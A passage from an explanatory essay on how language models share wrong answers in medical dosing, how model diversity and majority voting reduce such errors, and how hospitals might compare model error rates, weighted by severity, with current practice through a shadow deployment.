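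The 60% figure leaves open how often both models are wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two parts. When at least one model in a pair is wrong,

chance of the same wrong answer = chance that both are wrong × chance that they then agree

Suppose two models each answer 2% of dosing questions wrong, and both are wrong on 1%. If they choose the same wrong dose in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong dose for 0.6% of all questions. A nurse who compared the two answers would see no disagreement to warn of the error. If the models' errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong options, they would agree on a wrong dose for only about 0.013% of questions.

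Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions by compressing pairs of answers together, because answers with similar wording and structure shrink more. After correcting for answer length, similarity of meaning and the models' ability, they found that pairs of models whose answers had less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested. The relationship was modest (an average correlation of −0.22). When groups of five models chosen this way took a majority vote, they gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That gain is worthwhile, but about nine in ten of the wrong answers remained.

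Shared errors can also distort accuracy scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. Each of these models overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

### The argument from the available alternative

A model can make serious mistakes and still be worth using, because people make serious mistakes too. The clinicians in Nairobi and the health workers in Kano often made mistakes when they worked without a model. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no clinician to ask and would otherwise use a search engine or wait.

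Refusing to use a model until it is nearly perfect can also increase risk. Suppose a hospital's present method leads to ten dangerous doses in every 10,000 lookups and a model would lead to six. A manager who rejected the model because six is too many would accept four more dangerous doses per 10,000 lookups than necessary. The extra four might attract little attention because staff are used to them, but they would harm patients just as much.

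This argument is sound if the model is better than the alternative, but overall accuracy can't show whether it is. The hospital needs to know how often each method leads to each kind of error, and to weight the errors by severity. In this hypothetical comparison, the model makes fewer than half as many total errors as the alternative.

| Method | Minor errors per 10,000 lookups | Severe errors per 10,000 lookups |
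|---|---|---|
| Present method | 100 | 1 |
| Model | 40 | 3 |

The model makes 60 fewer minor errors than the present method but two more severe ones. It does less harm only if a severe error is less than 30 times as bad as a minor one. If a minor error means a slightly low dose of paracetamol and a severe one means a death, almost everyone would choose the present method.

Both error rates also have to be measured under the same conditions. Suppose the hospital took its present rate from incident reports, which include only the errors that someone noticed and reported, but had pharmacists check every answer from the model. The comparison would then make the model look worse than it is. Testing pharmacists without their reference books would bias the comparison in the model's favour. The model should also be compared with the help that staff or patients would otherwise have. At three in the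 morning, that may be a tired nurse with the guideline rather than a rested specialist.

The Kenyan trial came closer to this than any benchmark because it followed patients of clinicians with and without the tool in the same clinics, but it was too small to compare rates of rare, severe harm. Hong also compared models with a realistic alternative, Epoch AI's standard for employees, but the grades measured the quality of the work rather than the harm errors would cause.

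A hospital could make the comparison through a shadow deployment, in which nurses don't see the model's answers. Pharmacists would review every case where the model and the current method gave different doses, plus a random sample of cases where they agreed, since both could be wrong. The hospital would need about 80,000 lookups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one and three severe errors per 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 lookups a day, that would take one hospital more than a year. Ten similar hospitals using the same model could pool their results and finish in about six weeks.
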